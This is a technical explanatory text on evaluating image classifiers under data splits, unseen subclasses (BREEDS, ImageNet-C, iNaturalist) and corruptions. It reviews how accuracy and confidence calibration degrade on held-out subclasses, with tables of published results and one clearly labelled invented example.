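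Even two studies that use ImageNet-C may not be comparable. The benchmark's main score averages results across 15 corruptions, and its developers supplied four more for choosing settings. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* includes all 19 and tests each model on random samples of 100,000 images per severity level.

### Validation data that match the test

A class-disjoint split makes it harder for developers to choose settings. In miniImageNet, the 16 validation classes differ from the 20 test classes, so the settings that work best on the validation classes may not suit the test classes. With a random split, the validation and test images come from the same mixture of classes.

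*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compares 44 models on clean and altered copies of the same images. It splits the images within each class into a development set, used to choose the thresholds at which a system accepts an answer, and an evaluation set, used for the main analyses. If the two sets contained different classes, a threshold might fail only because the new classes were harder.

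Researchers often deliberately avoid matching the validation perturbations to the test perturbations, though. ImageNet-C is meant to measure performance on corruptions that are new to the model, so it provides four extra corruptions that developers can use to choose settings instead of the 15 test corruptions. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues likewise note that corruption tests do not involve choosing a model by its score on validation data that resembles the test data. A typical evaluation therefore uses the same classes for validation and testing, but not the same perturbations. If the goal were to measure performance on new breeds, the same reasoning would favour validation breeds that differ from both the training and the test breeds.

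### Who re-partitions, and what reasons they give

Published papers that re-divide miniImageNet usually give a simpler reason than these, which is to match an earlier paper. The examples below come from several fields, but they don't show how common the practice is.

A random split that one team made for convenience can become a standard for later work. One influential example came from semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. To use miniImageNet for this purpose, *Label Propagation for Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (2019) randomly assigned 500 images of each class to training and 100 to the test set. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) uses the same 500/100 split and describes its setup as emulating earlier work.

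Continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks one after another, provides more examples. *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?* (2022) notes that miniImageNet is divided into training, validation and test classes, but follows another paper in training on all 100 classes and testing on 100 held-out images from each. *SHIELD* (2025), which develops a defence against adversarial attacks, divides miniImageNet into groups of five classes to match an earlier setup and uses ten of the groups as tasks. The model trains on each task's new classes before it has to label them.

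*Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) uses all 100 classes too, and adds a version of miniImageNet with noise, blur and occlusion (objects partly hidden). It copies the strengths of these perturbations from an earlier survey to make results more comparable. Another variant, TIB's *Red Mini-ImageNet*, tests robustness to wrong labels in the training data rather than to altered test images. It has 50,000 training and 5,000 test images in 100 classes.

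Not every paper gives a reason. Zhou and colleagues used miniImageNet for ordinary classification with 100 labels but did not explain how they divided the images. They tested their models on three other collections, keeping only the classes also found in miniImageNet. ResNet-50 scored 62.6% on miniImageNet, 50.5% on newly collected photographs, 25.5% on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R and 4.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs.

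CUB's official split already divides images instead of species, so ordinary classification needs no re-partitioning. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) uses that split unchanged. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) keeps the official test set but takes 15% of the official training images for validation, leaving 5,094 for training. This gives matching validation data without changing the test set earlier papers reported results on.

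In retrieval and few-shot learning, researchers usually keep the class-disjoint split. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (2021), Panum, Wang and colleagues trained on the first half of the classes in CUB, Cars196 and Stanford Online Products and attacked images from the other half. They explain that this setup reflects an out-of-distribution scenario, a common application of such models. *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification* (2022) divides CUB into 100 training, 50 validation and 50 test species. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025), another robust few-shot method, keeps miniImageNet's split of 64 training, 16 validation and 20 test classes.

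Researchers who want comparable results therefore make opposite choices in different fields. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) keeps the 64/16/20 split so that every test class is new. Its researchers also tried to stay as close as possible to the results of an earlier few-shot paper, and re-splitting the data would have made that impossible.

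### What a random re-split costs

The main drawback of a random split is that it provides no evidence about classes absent from the data. This is a serious problem for a wildlife camera that will be moved to another continent, but not for a factory camera that inspects a fixed list of parts.

*Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library for making difficult data splits, explains that random splits also overestimate how well models predict the properties of new molecules. Chemical datasets contain many close variants of the same molecule, while the practical task is to make predictions about new chemistry. Chemists therefore often keep all molecules with the same core structure together, in either the training set or the test set, or train on older compounds and test on newer ones. Random splits of images can similarly put near-copies in both sets, which inflates accuracy even for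 familiar classes.

The other drawback is that results on a re-split cannot be compared with results on the published split. Zhou and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 62.6% on miniImageNet and Vinyals and colleagues' best model scored 46.6%, but these scores do not show which model is better. The ResNet-50 chose among 100 classes it had seen in training, where guessing gives 1%, while the few-shot model chose among five new ones, where guessing gives 20%.

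Re-splits can also be hard to reproduce. Vinyals and colleagues did not release their original class split, so *Task Augmentation by Rotating for Meta-Learning* (2020) uses the later and more common one. A random re-split can be equally hard to reproduce if its developers give the totals but not the list of files. *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?* lists 5,594 training and 6,194 test images for CUB, which is 400 fewer training images and 400 more test images than in the official split. From the totals alone, a reader can't tell whether this is a different split or a typing error.

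### Measuring both effects with four cells

A researcher can address both questions by measuring accuracy on clean and perturbed images of both seen and unseen subclasses, which gives four conditions, or cells. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Clean | Perturbed | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen subclasses | 90% | 60% | 30 | 67% |
| Unseen subclasses | 60% | 35% | 25 | 58% |

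The perturbation lowers accuracy by 30 points on seen subclasses and 25 on unseen ones, while the model keeps 67% of its accuracy on seen subclasses (60/90) and 58% on unseen ones (35/60). The perturbation therefore does less damage to unseen subclasses when measured by points lost, but more when measured by the share of accuracy kept. Both calculations are correct. Points lost give the number of extra errors, 300 or 250 per 1,000 images, which is what matters to someone who has to pay for each error. The share kept gives the chance that an image classified correctly when clean is still classified correctly when perturbed, provided the perturbation never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

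The same ambiguity affects any claim that the two problems make each other worse. The perturbation alone lowers accuracy by 30 points on seen subclasses, and unfamiliarity alone lowers it by 30 points on clean images. If the losses added up, accuracy with both would be 90 − 30 − 30 = 30%, and the actual 35% is better than that. If each problem left two thirds of the accuracy, the result would be 90% × 2/3 × 2/3 = 40%, and the actual 35% is worse. A paper that reports an interaction between perturbation and unfamiliarity therefore needs to specify which prediction it uses.

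The 35% figure alone cannot separate the effect of the perturbation from the effect of new subclasses. It could come from a model that scores 36% on clean images of unseen subclasses and loses little accuracy when they are perturbed, or from one that scores 90% on those clean images and loses most of its accuracy when they are blurred. The first model probably needs training images of more breeds, and the second probably needs training on altered images. The two 60% figures in the table also have different causes, since one comes from the perturbation and the other from new subclasses.

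Published results also show that a comparison can change depending on whether losses are measured in percentage points or as a share of the original accuracy. In *A Deep Dive into Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu, 2020), a weak attack on a model that identifies birds from descriptions lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 45.4% on seen species and from 25.6% to 18.5% on unseen ones. The model lost more percentage points on seen species (19.2, compared with 7.1 on unseen ones), but it kept about the same share of its original accuracy on both, 70% and 72%.

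In their later paper, *How Robust are Discriminatively Trained Zero-Shot Learning Models?*, Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2022) report the accuracy lost to corruptions as a share of clean accuracy. Unseen classes lost more than seen ones on a dataset of animals, about the same on CUB, and slightly less on a dataset of scenes.

A much larger study also supports measuring the combined cell directly. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained and tested more than 100,000 models on eight datasets. They found that two or more simultaneous shifts usually hurt performance more than a single shift does, with some exceptions.

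### Building the four cells from one dataset

The subclass hold-out in the running example already provides both test sets, with 2,000 images of seen subclasses and 10,000 of unseen ones. The researcher sets aside 1,000 of the 8,000 training images for validation, which leaves 7,000 for training.

The researcher trains one model on the 7,000 images, chooses its settings with the 1,000 validation images and makes no further changes. The researcher then runs the model on the two test sets to fill in the clean cells of the table, applies the same perturbation to all 12,000 test images, and runs the model again to fill in the perturbed cells. A corruption must have the same severity for seen and unseen subclasses, and an attack must have the same distance limit and number of steps. Otherwise, a difference between the table's rows could come from the strength of the perturbation.

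Each superclass should also have equal weight in every cell. This happens automatically in the running example, but real datasets are often uneven. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), a study of unfamiliar subclasses, uses one dataset with 25 superclasses, 383 seen subclasses and 3,872 unseen ones. Some superclasses, such as dogs, have many more seen subclasses than others, such as fungi, so the researchers balance the test set across superclasses. They also adjust a corruption until it lowers accuracy as much as the new subclasses do, so that they can compare the two kinds of failure at equal accuracy. Accuracy is also equal in the invented table, at 60% in both cells where only one thing has changed.

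The held-out subclasses may be harder than the others, even for a model trained on them. To check, the researcher can swap the two groups, train a second model on huskies, dachshunds and the other 18 held-out subclasses, and repeat the four measurements. Each subclass is then seen by one model and unseen by the other, so averaging the results over both models largely cancels out differences in difficulty between the groups.

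This design includes the random-split evaluation, because the two seen cells test the model on new images of the 20 training subclasses. But holding out subclasses makes the training set smaller and less varied, so a researcher who also needs a score for the full dataset has to train another model on a random split of all 40 subclasses.

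## How is a subclass hold-out built, and how much accuracy do models lose on it?

The best-known subclass hold-out benchmark is BREEDS, a set of four tasks made from ImageNet photographs. Each task groups ImageNet classes under broader labels, with a random half of the classes in each group used for training and the other half for testing. In the original 2020 tests, standard ResNets correctly labelled about 90% of new images from familiar subclasses but only 42% to 63% of images from unfamiliar ones. Large pretrained models lose much less accuracy. By 2022, one had passed 90% on unfamiliar subclasses in the benchmark's animal task.

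### Early tests on held-out subtypes

In the 2018 version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who developed ImageNet-C, measured what they called subtype robustness, meaning accuracy on unseen subclasses of familiar categories. They collected 10,000 icons in 50 broad classes from companies such as Apple and Microsoft. They removed 50 subtypes from the training set, such as ducks from the class "bird", and trained three networks to name the broad class. The networks labelled 57.5% to 60.0% of the held-out icons correctly. The same three network designs scored 97% to 98% when the test icons were new versions of icons in the training set, such as a football that Google had redrawn for a later release of Android. This second test was much easier because its icons were nearly copies of the training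 icons.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also used CIFAR-100, whose 20 superclasses have five subclasses each. They held out one, two, three or four subclasses from every superclass and averaged the results. The network mislabelled 59.7% of images from held-out subclasses, compared with 13.2% of images from subclasses it had trained on.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's largest test, which also appears in an appendix to the 2019 version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, uses two versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-1K has the 1,000 classes on which most models train, and ImageNet-22K is a much larger collection that includes them. They chose 25 broad types, such as bird, fungus and vehicle, and counted a subtype as seen if it was in ImageNet-1K and as unseen if it was only in ImageNet-22K. They took eight networks already trained on ImageNet-1K and retrained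 only the last layer of each to choose among the 25 broad types. The networks were noticeably less accurate on unseen subtypes. Those with higher ordinary ImageNet accuracy did better on unseen subtypes, but no design did much better than this trend would predict.

In this test, whether a subtype is seen or unseen depends on which classes the ImageNet-1K organisers chose, so the unseen subtypes may be harder for reasons other than being new to the network.

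### Building the BREEDS tasks

In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) avoided this problem by dividing the subclasses at random. They call the training subclasses the source domain and the held-out subclasses the target domain, so their "source accuracy" is seen accuracy and their "target accuracy" is unseen accuracy.

Building a subclass hold-out requires sensible superclasses to divide. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and WordNet's categories often make little visual sense. It puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", although they look nothing alike. Its "dog" branch is 25 times as large as its "cat" branch, so two categories at the same depth can differ greatly in how specific they are. A word can also belong to several categories. In one set of superclasses that earlier researchers produced by automatically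 clustering WordNet, "covering" and "commodity" shared 49 ImageNet classes, so a picture from any of those classes would have two correct labels.

Santurkar and colleagues repaired the hierarchy by hand to group things that look alike and to put equally specific categories at the same depth. They deleted abstract categories such as "covering", moved the members of deleted categories to new parents, merged redundant levels, and inserted extra levels where a category sat too high. They also dropped ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere. In the repaired hierarchy, every class has exactly one parent. The work grows with the number of classes rather than the number of images, so it takes less effort than collecting new photographs.

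The next choice is the level in the category hierarchy, counted down from the root, "entity". A level near the root gives broad labels. In Entity-13, a model trains on tigers, hippopotamuses and other mammals, then has to label an armadillo "mammal". Two levels further down, in Living-17, it trains on sloth bears and American black bears, then has to label polar bears and brown bears "bear".

To balance the task, Santurkar and colleagues left out superclasses with too few subclasses and randomly drew the same number of subclasses from each of the others. They then randomly assigned half of each superclass's subclasses to training and half to testing. Within each subclass, they kept ImageNet's own division into training and validation images.

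| Task | Level | Superclasses | Subclasses per superclass | Held-out subclasses in total | Test images of held-out subclasses | Example (training → held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 3 | 13 | 20 | 130 | 6,500 | Mammal: tiger → llama |
| Entity-30 | 4 | 30 | 8 | 120 | 6,000 | Vegetable: cucumber → cauliflower |
| Living-17 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 34 | 1,700 | Bear: sloth bear → brown bear |
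| Non-living-26 | 5 | 26 | 4 | 52 | 2,600 | Boat: gondola → canoe |

The image counts follow from ImageNet's 50 validation images per class. Like the running example, Living-17 has two training subclasses and two held-out subclasses under each label.

Dividing the same subclasses differently can change the score greatly. Santurkar and colleagues compared their random divisions with deliberately easy ones, where the held-out subclasses are closely related to the training subclasses, and hard ones, where they are only distantly related. Accuracy on the subclasses seen in training stayed about the same, but accuracy on the held-out subclasses varied greatly and was lowest on the hard divisions.

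### Can people do the task?

If the superclasses made no visual sense, we could learn little about a model from a low score. Even after the repair, some members look out of place. "Footwear" in Entity-30 includes a swimsuit and a knee pad, and "timepiece" in Non-living-26 includes a parking meter.

Santurkar and colleagues therefore tested the groupings on paid workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw two unnamed groups of 20 images, taken from the training subclasses of two superclasses, and sorted 12 more images into the groups. These 12 images came from held-out subclasses in the main test and from the training subclasses in a control test. The researchers paired every superclass with three others chosen at random and gave each task to three workers.

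The workers' accuracy fell only slightly on held-out subclasses. On Entity-30 and Living-17, the difference was within the margin of error. The workers also did better on the BREEDS groupings than on similar ones taken from the unrepaired WordNet hierarchy, which suggests that the repair helped.

To compare the network with people, the researchers gave their best network, DenseNet-121, the same choice between two superclasses. It was more accurate than the workers on familiar subclasses and less accurate on unfamiliar ones. But the workers could use what they already knew about the world, even with the group names hidden. Someone who sees a group of black bears and sloth bears can put a polar bear with them because they already know it is a bear, whereas the network had trained only on the BREEDS images. The experiment is good evidence that the labels make sense to people, but weaker evidence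 that people generalise better than networks from the same examples.

### How much accuracy the networks lost

Santurkar and colleagues trained six networks from scratch on the superclass labels, ranging from AlexNet to DenseNet-121. In most cases, accuracy fell by more than 30% on the held-out subclasses. They also report relative accuracy, the share of its accuracy that a model keeps:

relative accuracy = unseen accuracy / seen accuracy

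The table shows the results for ResNet-50. For the last column, the researchers retrained the network's final layer on images of the held-out subclasses.

| Task | Seen accuracy | Unseen accuracy | Points lost | Relative accuracy | Accuracy on held-out subclasses after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 29 | 68% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 38 | 57% | 77.6% |
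| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 34 | 63% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 46 | 47% | 76.6% |

The four tasks differ in several ways, so these scores do not show which kind of category is hardest. ResNet-50 lost the least accuracy on Entity-13, even though that task has the broadest labels, which should make it difficult. One likely reason is that each Entity-13 label has ten training subclasses, while labels in the other tasks have two or four. Some held-out subclasses also have close relatives in the training set. For instance, six of the ten held-out mammals are dog breeds, and the network trained on three other breeds.

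Within a task, the networks' accuracy on subclasses seen in training was fairly even across superclasses, but the drop in accuracy on held-out subclasses varied widely, which an average doesn't show. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that some superclasses may be broader than others, or that networks may be more sensitive to new subclasses in some categories.

The reported 95% confidence interval for ResNet-50's unseen accuracy on Living-17 is ±2.4 points, but it applies only to these 34 held-out subclasses. For unseen animals in general, the interval could be about ±7 points if accuracy varied between subclasses as much as in the running example.

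In the BREEDS experiments, networks with higher accuracy on seen subclasses generally also had higher relative accuracy, meaning they kept a larger share of their accuracy on unseen subclasses. Suppose that AlexNet scored 80% on seen subclasses and 48% on unseen ones, and so kept 60% of its accuracy. A network with 90% seen accuracy would score 54% on unseen subclasses if it kept the same share. The better networks usually scored above such proportional estimates, although their accuracy still dropped substantially on unseen subclasses.

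### What retraining the last layer recovers

The early layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers called features, which might reflect fur, wheels or a curved outline. The last layer combines the features into a score for each label. A network can fail on a new subclass because its features miss something important, or because its last layer gives useful features the wrong weights.

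To separate these causes, Santurkar and colleagues kept the features fixed and retrained only the last layer on training images of the held-out subclasses. For ResNet-50, this recovered between 58% (on Entity-13) and 81% (on Living-17) of the lost accuracy, so the features already contained much of the necessary information. The recovery may be slightly overstated, because they tried 13 learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and kept the one with the best test accuracy.

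Networks trained entirely on the held-out subclasses scored higher still. This shows that the original networks did badly on those subclasses mainly because they hadn't been trained on them, not because the subclasses were too hard to learn. It also shows that the fixed features lacked some information that a network can learn by training on those subclasses directly.

Retraining the last layer also nearly removed the differences between the easy, random and hard divisions. Even on the hard divisions, the networks had learned features that worked fairly well for subclasses only distantly related to the training ones. However, accuracy after retraining no longer measures performance on unseen subclasses, because the last layer has been trained on the test subclasses. It estimates the accuracy a developer could reach after collecting labelled images of the new subclasses.

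### Training methods meant to improve robustness

Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether methods designed for altered images help with new subclasses. They used four:

- Adversarial training uses attacked images, here with a distance limit *ε* of 0.5 or 1.
- Erase noise hides a randomly placed rectangle in some training images.
- Gaussian noise adds a small random change to every pixel.
- Stylised training repaints the images with different textures, which encourages the network to rely on shape.

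The results for ResNet-18 on Entity-13 were as follows.

| Training method | Seen accuracy | Unseen accuracy | Relative accuracy | Accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.9% | 61.5% | 67.7% | 76.7% |
| Adversarial, *ε* = 0.5 | 89.2% | 61.1% | 68.5% | 74.9% |
| Adversarial, *ε* = 1 | 88.5% | 58.5% | 66.2% | 73.4% |
| Erase noise | 91.0% | 62.8% | 69.0% | 78.1% |
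| Gaussian noise | 77.0% | 47.9% | 62.2% | 70.4% |
| Stylised images | 76.9% | 50.2% | 65.3% | 65.9% |

No method came close to closing the gap. Erase noise did best here, but its 1.3-point advantage is about as large as the margin of error on each score. On the same task, erase noise lowered the larger ResNet-34's accuracy on unseen subclasses from 63.5% to 62.7%.

The effect of adversarial training depended on the task and the network. With *ε* = 0.5, it raised ResNet-50's relative accuracy from 68.3% to 70.1% on Entity-13 but lowered it from 63.0% to 61.6% on Living-17. After the last layer was retrained, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 beat the standard one on all four tasks, by 0.8 to 2.3 points. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 did worse than the standard one on all four.

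Training with Gaussian noise or stylised images lowered accuracy on both seen and unseen subclasses by more than 10 points in the table. Santurkar and colleagues tried only one strength of Gaussian noise and expected a better-chosen strength to do about as well as adversarial training. They took the poor results with stylised images as a sign that texture helps networks recognise new subclasses.

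Relative accuracy accounts for the effect of these methods on seen accuracy, but it can be misleading on its own and is useful only when a paper also reports seen and unseen accuracy. On Entity-30, adversarial training with *ε* = 1 raised ResNet-50's relative accuracy from 57.3% to 58.9% even though unseen accuracy fell from 51.2% to 51.0%, because seen accuracy fell by more. A model that guesses at random has a relative accuracy of 100%, because it is equally bad on seen and unseen subclasses.

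### Pretrained models and recent results

Developers now often start with a model pretrained on a large general collection of images and adapt it to their task. How they adapt it affects how well it handles new subclasses. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on ten tests of distribution shift, including Living-17 and Entity-30. Training only a new last layer gave an average accuracy of 83% on familiar data and 66% on shifted data. Updating every layer, known as full fine-tuning, gave 85% and 59%.

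They attribute the problem to the new last layer, which starts with random weights. While that layer is still inaccurate, training also changes the earlier layers to fit the training images. The features of unfamiliar images change less, so they no longer match the features the last layer was trained on. Training the last layer first and then updating the whole network largely avoided this, and raised accuracy on shifted data by about 10 points compared with full fine-tuning alone.

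In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested seven pretrained models on Living-17, using four fine-tuning methods on each. They chose the settings using only validation images from the training subclasses. The table gives each model's result with the method that did best on unseen subclasses. ImageNet-21k is a large version of ImageNet, similar to ImageNet-22K.

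| Model | Pretraining data | Seen accuracy | Unseen accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 98.7% | 94.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images and text from the web | 98.7% | 90.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 98.6% | 89.5% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K, without labels | 98.4% | 88.2% |
| BiT ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Images and text from the web | 98.2% | 83.2% |
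| BiT ResNet-101 | ImageNet-21k | 98.4% | 83.1% |

All seven did far better than the 58.2% of the ResNet-50 trained from scratch, although pretraining on ImageNet can include the same animals that Living-17 holds out. A gap still remained, with the larger CLIP model mislabelling 1.3% of images from seen subclasses and 9.5% from unseen ones, about seven times the rate.

Accuracy on seen subclasses was also a poor predictor of differences in accuracy on unseen ones. With a standard training method, the larger CLIP model scored 98.4% on seen subclasses and 84.2% on unseen ones. Freezing its first layer during fine-tuning raised seen accuracy by only 0.3 points but unseen accuracy by 6.3 points. These scores date from 2022, so pretrained models can now do at least this well.

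Models trained from scratch have improved less. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) still found losses of 29 to 39 points on Living-17 and Non-living-26, and ImageNet pretraining barely changed the loss on a separate test whose unseen subclasses are not in ImageNet-1K. On Living-17 and Entity-30, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers have higher accuracy on unseen subclasses at a given accuracy on seen ones.

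Outside a benchmark, images of new subclasses usually arrive without labels, so developers cannot measure the loss of accuracy directly. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used all four BREEDS tasks to test methods that estimate accuracy without labels. All nine existing methods had larger errors on novel subclasses than on familiar ones in every task. On Living-17, the simplest method, which uses a model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy, was off by an average of 9.0 points for familiar subclasses and 22.1 for novel ones. Li and colleagues combined the model's predictions with those of CLIP, which reduced the average error on novel subclasses to 5.4 points.

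## Can a model's confidence be trusted on unseen subclasses?

The confidence an image classifier attaches to each label it predicts usually can't be trusted on unseen subclasses, because it stays high while accuracy falls. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* reports that networks trained from scratch lost 29 to 40 points of accuracy on the unseen subclasses of four datasets, but only 7 to 16 points of confidence. Corrupted images lowered confidence much more for the same loss of accuracy. A corruption test on a random split can therefore make a model's confidence look more reliable than it will be on new subclasses.

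### Calibration and failure detection

A classifier converts its scores for the labels into probabilities, and the model's confidence is the largest of these. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Researchers sort the test images into bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. If bin *i* holds *n*ᵢ of the *n* images, then

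ECE = sum over bins of (*n*ᵢ / *n*) × |accuracy in bin *i* − average confidence in bin *i*|

Suppose a model gives an average confidence of 95% to 600 images and is right on 93% of them. It gives an average confidence of 70% to another 400 and is right on 60% of those. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 percentage points.

Failure detection uses low confidence to pick out errors. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means confidence separates correct from wrong predictions perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

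A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it gives 60% confidence to every image and is right on 60% of them, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5. If it is still right on 60% of images but gives 99% confidence to those and 98% to the rest, its AUROC is 1 but its ECE is almost 39 points. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should decide which property an application needs. A system that passes its least confident images to a person only needs to rank images in the right order, while a doctor who reads "90% certain" on a screen needs the model to be right about 90% of the time when it shows that figure.

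### Confidence on seen and unseen subclasses

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* uses five datasets. ImageNet-25 follows Hendrycks and Dietterich's test with 25 broad types, where subclasses outside ImageNet-1K count as unseen. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are BREEDS tasks. For iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, the labels are 25 biological orders, with 3,427 species for training and another 3,427 for testing. For CIFAR-100, the researchers trained on three of the five subclasses in each superclass and held out the other two.

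They trained five architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt-T (2022), to predict the superclass, but used only the two smallest on CIFAR-100. All started from random weights, and the researchers used separate images of the seen subclasses to choose settings. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, except on CIFAR-100, where it gives those for ResNet-18. Each cell shows the figure for seen subclasses, then for unseen ones.

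| Dataset | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE (points) | Failure-detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7% → 44.8% | 90.9% → 78.5% | 6.2 → 33.8 | 0.89 → 0.73 |
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5 → 21.7 | 0.93 → 0.78 |
| Living-17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5 → 27.6 | 0.93 → 0.75 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4 → 26.5 | 0.92 → 0.76 |
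| iNaturalist | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3 → 19.3 | 0.90 → 0.85 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rose on unseen subclasses for all 22 combinations of network and dataset, by 5 to 28 points. Nearly all of it was overconfidence. On Living-17, for example, ResNet-50's confidence on unseen animals averaged 84%, but its accuracy was 57%. On iNaturalist, accuracy fell by only 7 to 13 points and confidence by 2 to 4. Each order in iNaturalist has about 137 species in training, so a held-out species often has close relatives among them.

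Newer architectures were not better calibrated. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 had the largest rise in ECE on ImageNet-25 and Living-17, and ConvNeXt-T had the largest on Nonliving-26.

Confidence also became less useful for telling right predictions from wrong ones. On Living-17, in pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, the wrong one had higher confidence about 7% of the time for seen subclasses and 25% for unseen ones. If a developer chose a confidence cutoff using seen subclasses, it would therefore let through many more mistakes on unseen ones.

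ECE can depend on how researchers draw the bins, especially when most predictions fall into the top bin. On ImageNet-25, 80% of predictions for seen subclasses fell there. Switching to bins with equal numbers of images changed the rise in ECE by at most 0.7 points, and two measures that use no bins also got worse in all 22 cases. Most figures come from a single training run, but a second run with different starting weights gave similar gaps.

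### Why corrupted images give a different picture

Researchers already knew that distribution shifts can harm calibration. The study tested whether unseen subclasses behave like corruptions by applying the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to the test images of seen subclasses. For each corruption, it estimated how much confidence fell at the severity where accuracy dropped as much as it does on unseen subclasses. It excluded any corruption that could not match that drop in accuracy within its five severities, which left 14 on ImageNet-25, 11 on each BREEDS task and only 3 on iNaturalist.

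| Dataset | Confidence lost to unseen subclasses (points) | Confidence lost to corruption at equal accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| Living-17 | 8.9 | 19.0 |
| Nonliving-26 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
| iNaturalist | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Average | 9.9 | 17.3 |

Suppose a company tests its Living-17 classifier only on corrupted photographs of familiar kinds of animal, then sets an alarm to sound when average confidence drops by 15 points. A typical corruption that lowers accuracy by 32 points would trigger the alarm, because confidence would fall by 19 points. If new kinds of animal lowered accuracy by the same amount, confidence would fall by only 9 points and the alarm would not sound. The company could not have discovered this from a random split, however many corruptions it tested.

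The researchers ran this comparison only on ResNet-50 trained from scratch. The result may not hold for pretrained networks, as a further experiment suggests.

### The effect of pretraining

The ImageNet-25 tests also included a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K, with its features fixed and a new last layer. Its accuracy fell by 28.0 points on unseen subclasses, about as much as that of the network trained from scratch, but its confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2. Its ECE therefore rose less, by 12.8 points compared with 19.2.

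For the pretrained network, the difference between unseen subclasses and corrupted images nearly disappeared. For each point of accuracy lost, its confidence fell by 0.52 points on unseen subclasses and 0.56 on corrupted images. The confidence of the network trained from scratch fell by 0.37 and 0.76 points. Comparing the two at equal accuracy loss implies a corruption figure of about 0.61, still well above 0.37. A corruption test would therefore have given a fair idea of how this pretrained network's confidence responds to a loss of accuracy on new subclasses, though the network was still overconfident on them.

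Training on finer labels does not seem to explain the improvement. On CIFAR-100 and the BREEDS tasks, the researchers trained networks to name the seen subclasses, then froze the features and trained a last layer to predict the superclasses. This changed the rise in ECE by less than 6 points in either direction. ImageNet-1K may have helped because it contains many more classes than the 383 seen subclasses, but the experiment did not test this.

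### Recalibration with familiar images

Developers often correct overconfidence after training with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number *T* before converting them to probabilities:

probability of label *j* = exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*) / sum over all labels *k* of exp(*z*ₖ / *T*)

A *T* above 1 lowers confidence without changing the predicted label. For example, with raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, raising *T* from 1 to 2 lowers confidence from 84% to 63%.

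When the researchers chose *T* on images of seen subclasses, ResNet-50's ECE on those subclasses fell to between 1.4 and 2.2 points on the four larger datasets. On unseen subclasses, it fell from 21.7 to 17.8 points on ImageNet-25, from 27.6 to 19.6 on Living-17 and from 19.3 to 8.3 on iNaturalist. Vector scaling, which adjusts each label separately, did worse than temperature scaling on unseen subclasses on three of the four datasets, perhaps because it fitted the seen subclasses too closely.

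The researchers found a suitable temperature when they chose *T* using labelled images of the unseen subclasses. It was about 2 to 3, instead of 1.2 to 1.7, and it lowered ECE on those subclasses to between 2 and 5 points. But the same temperature made the model underconfident on seen subclasses, raising their ECE to about 10. A developer would therefore need a way to recognise images of unseen subclasses and apply this temperature only to them.

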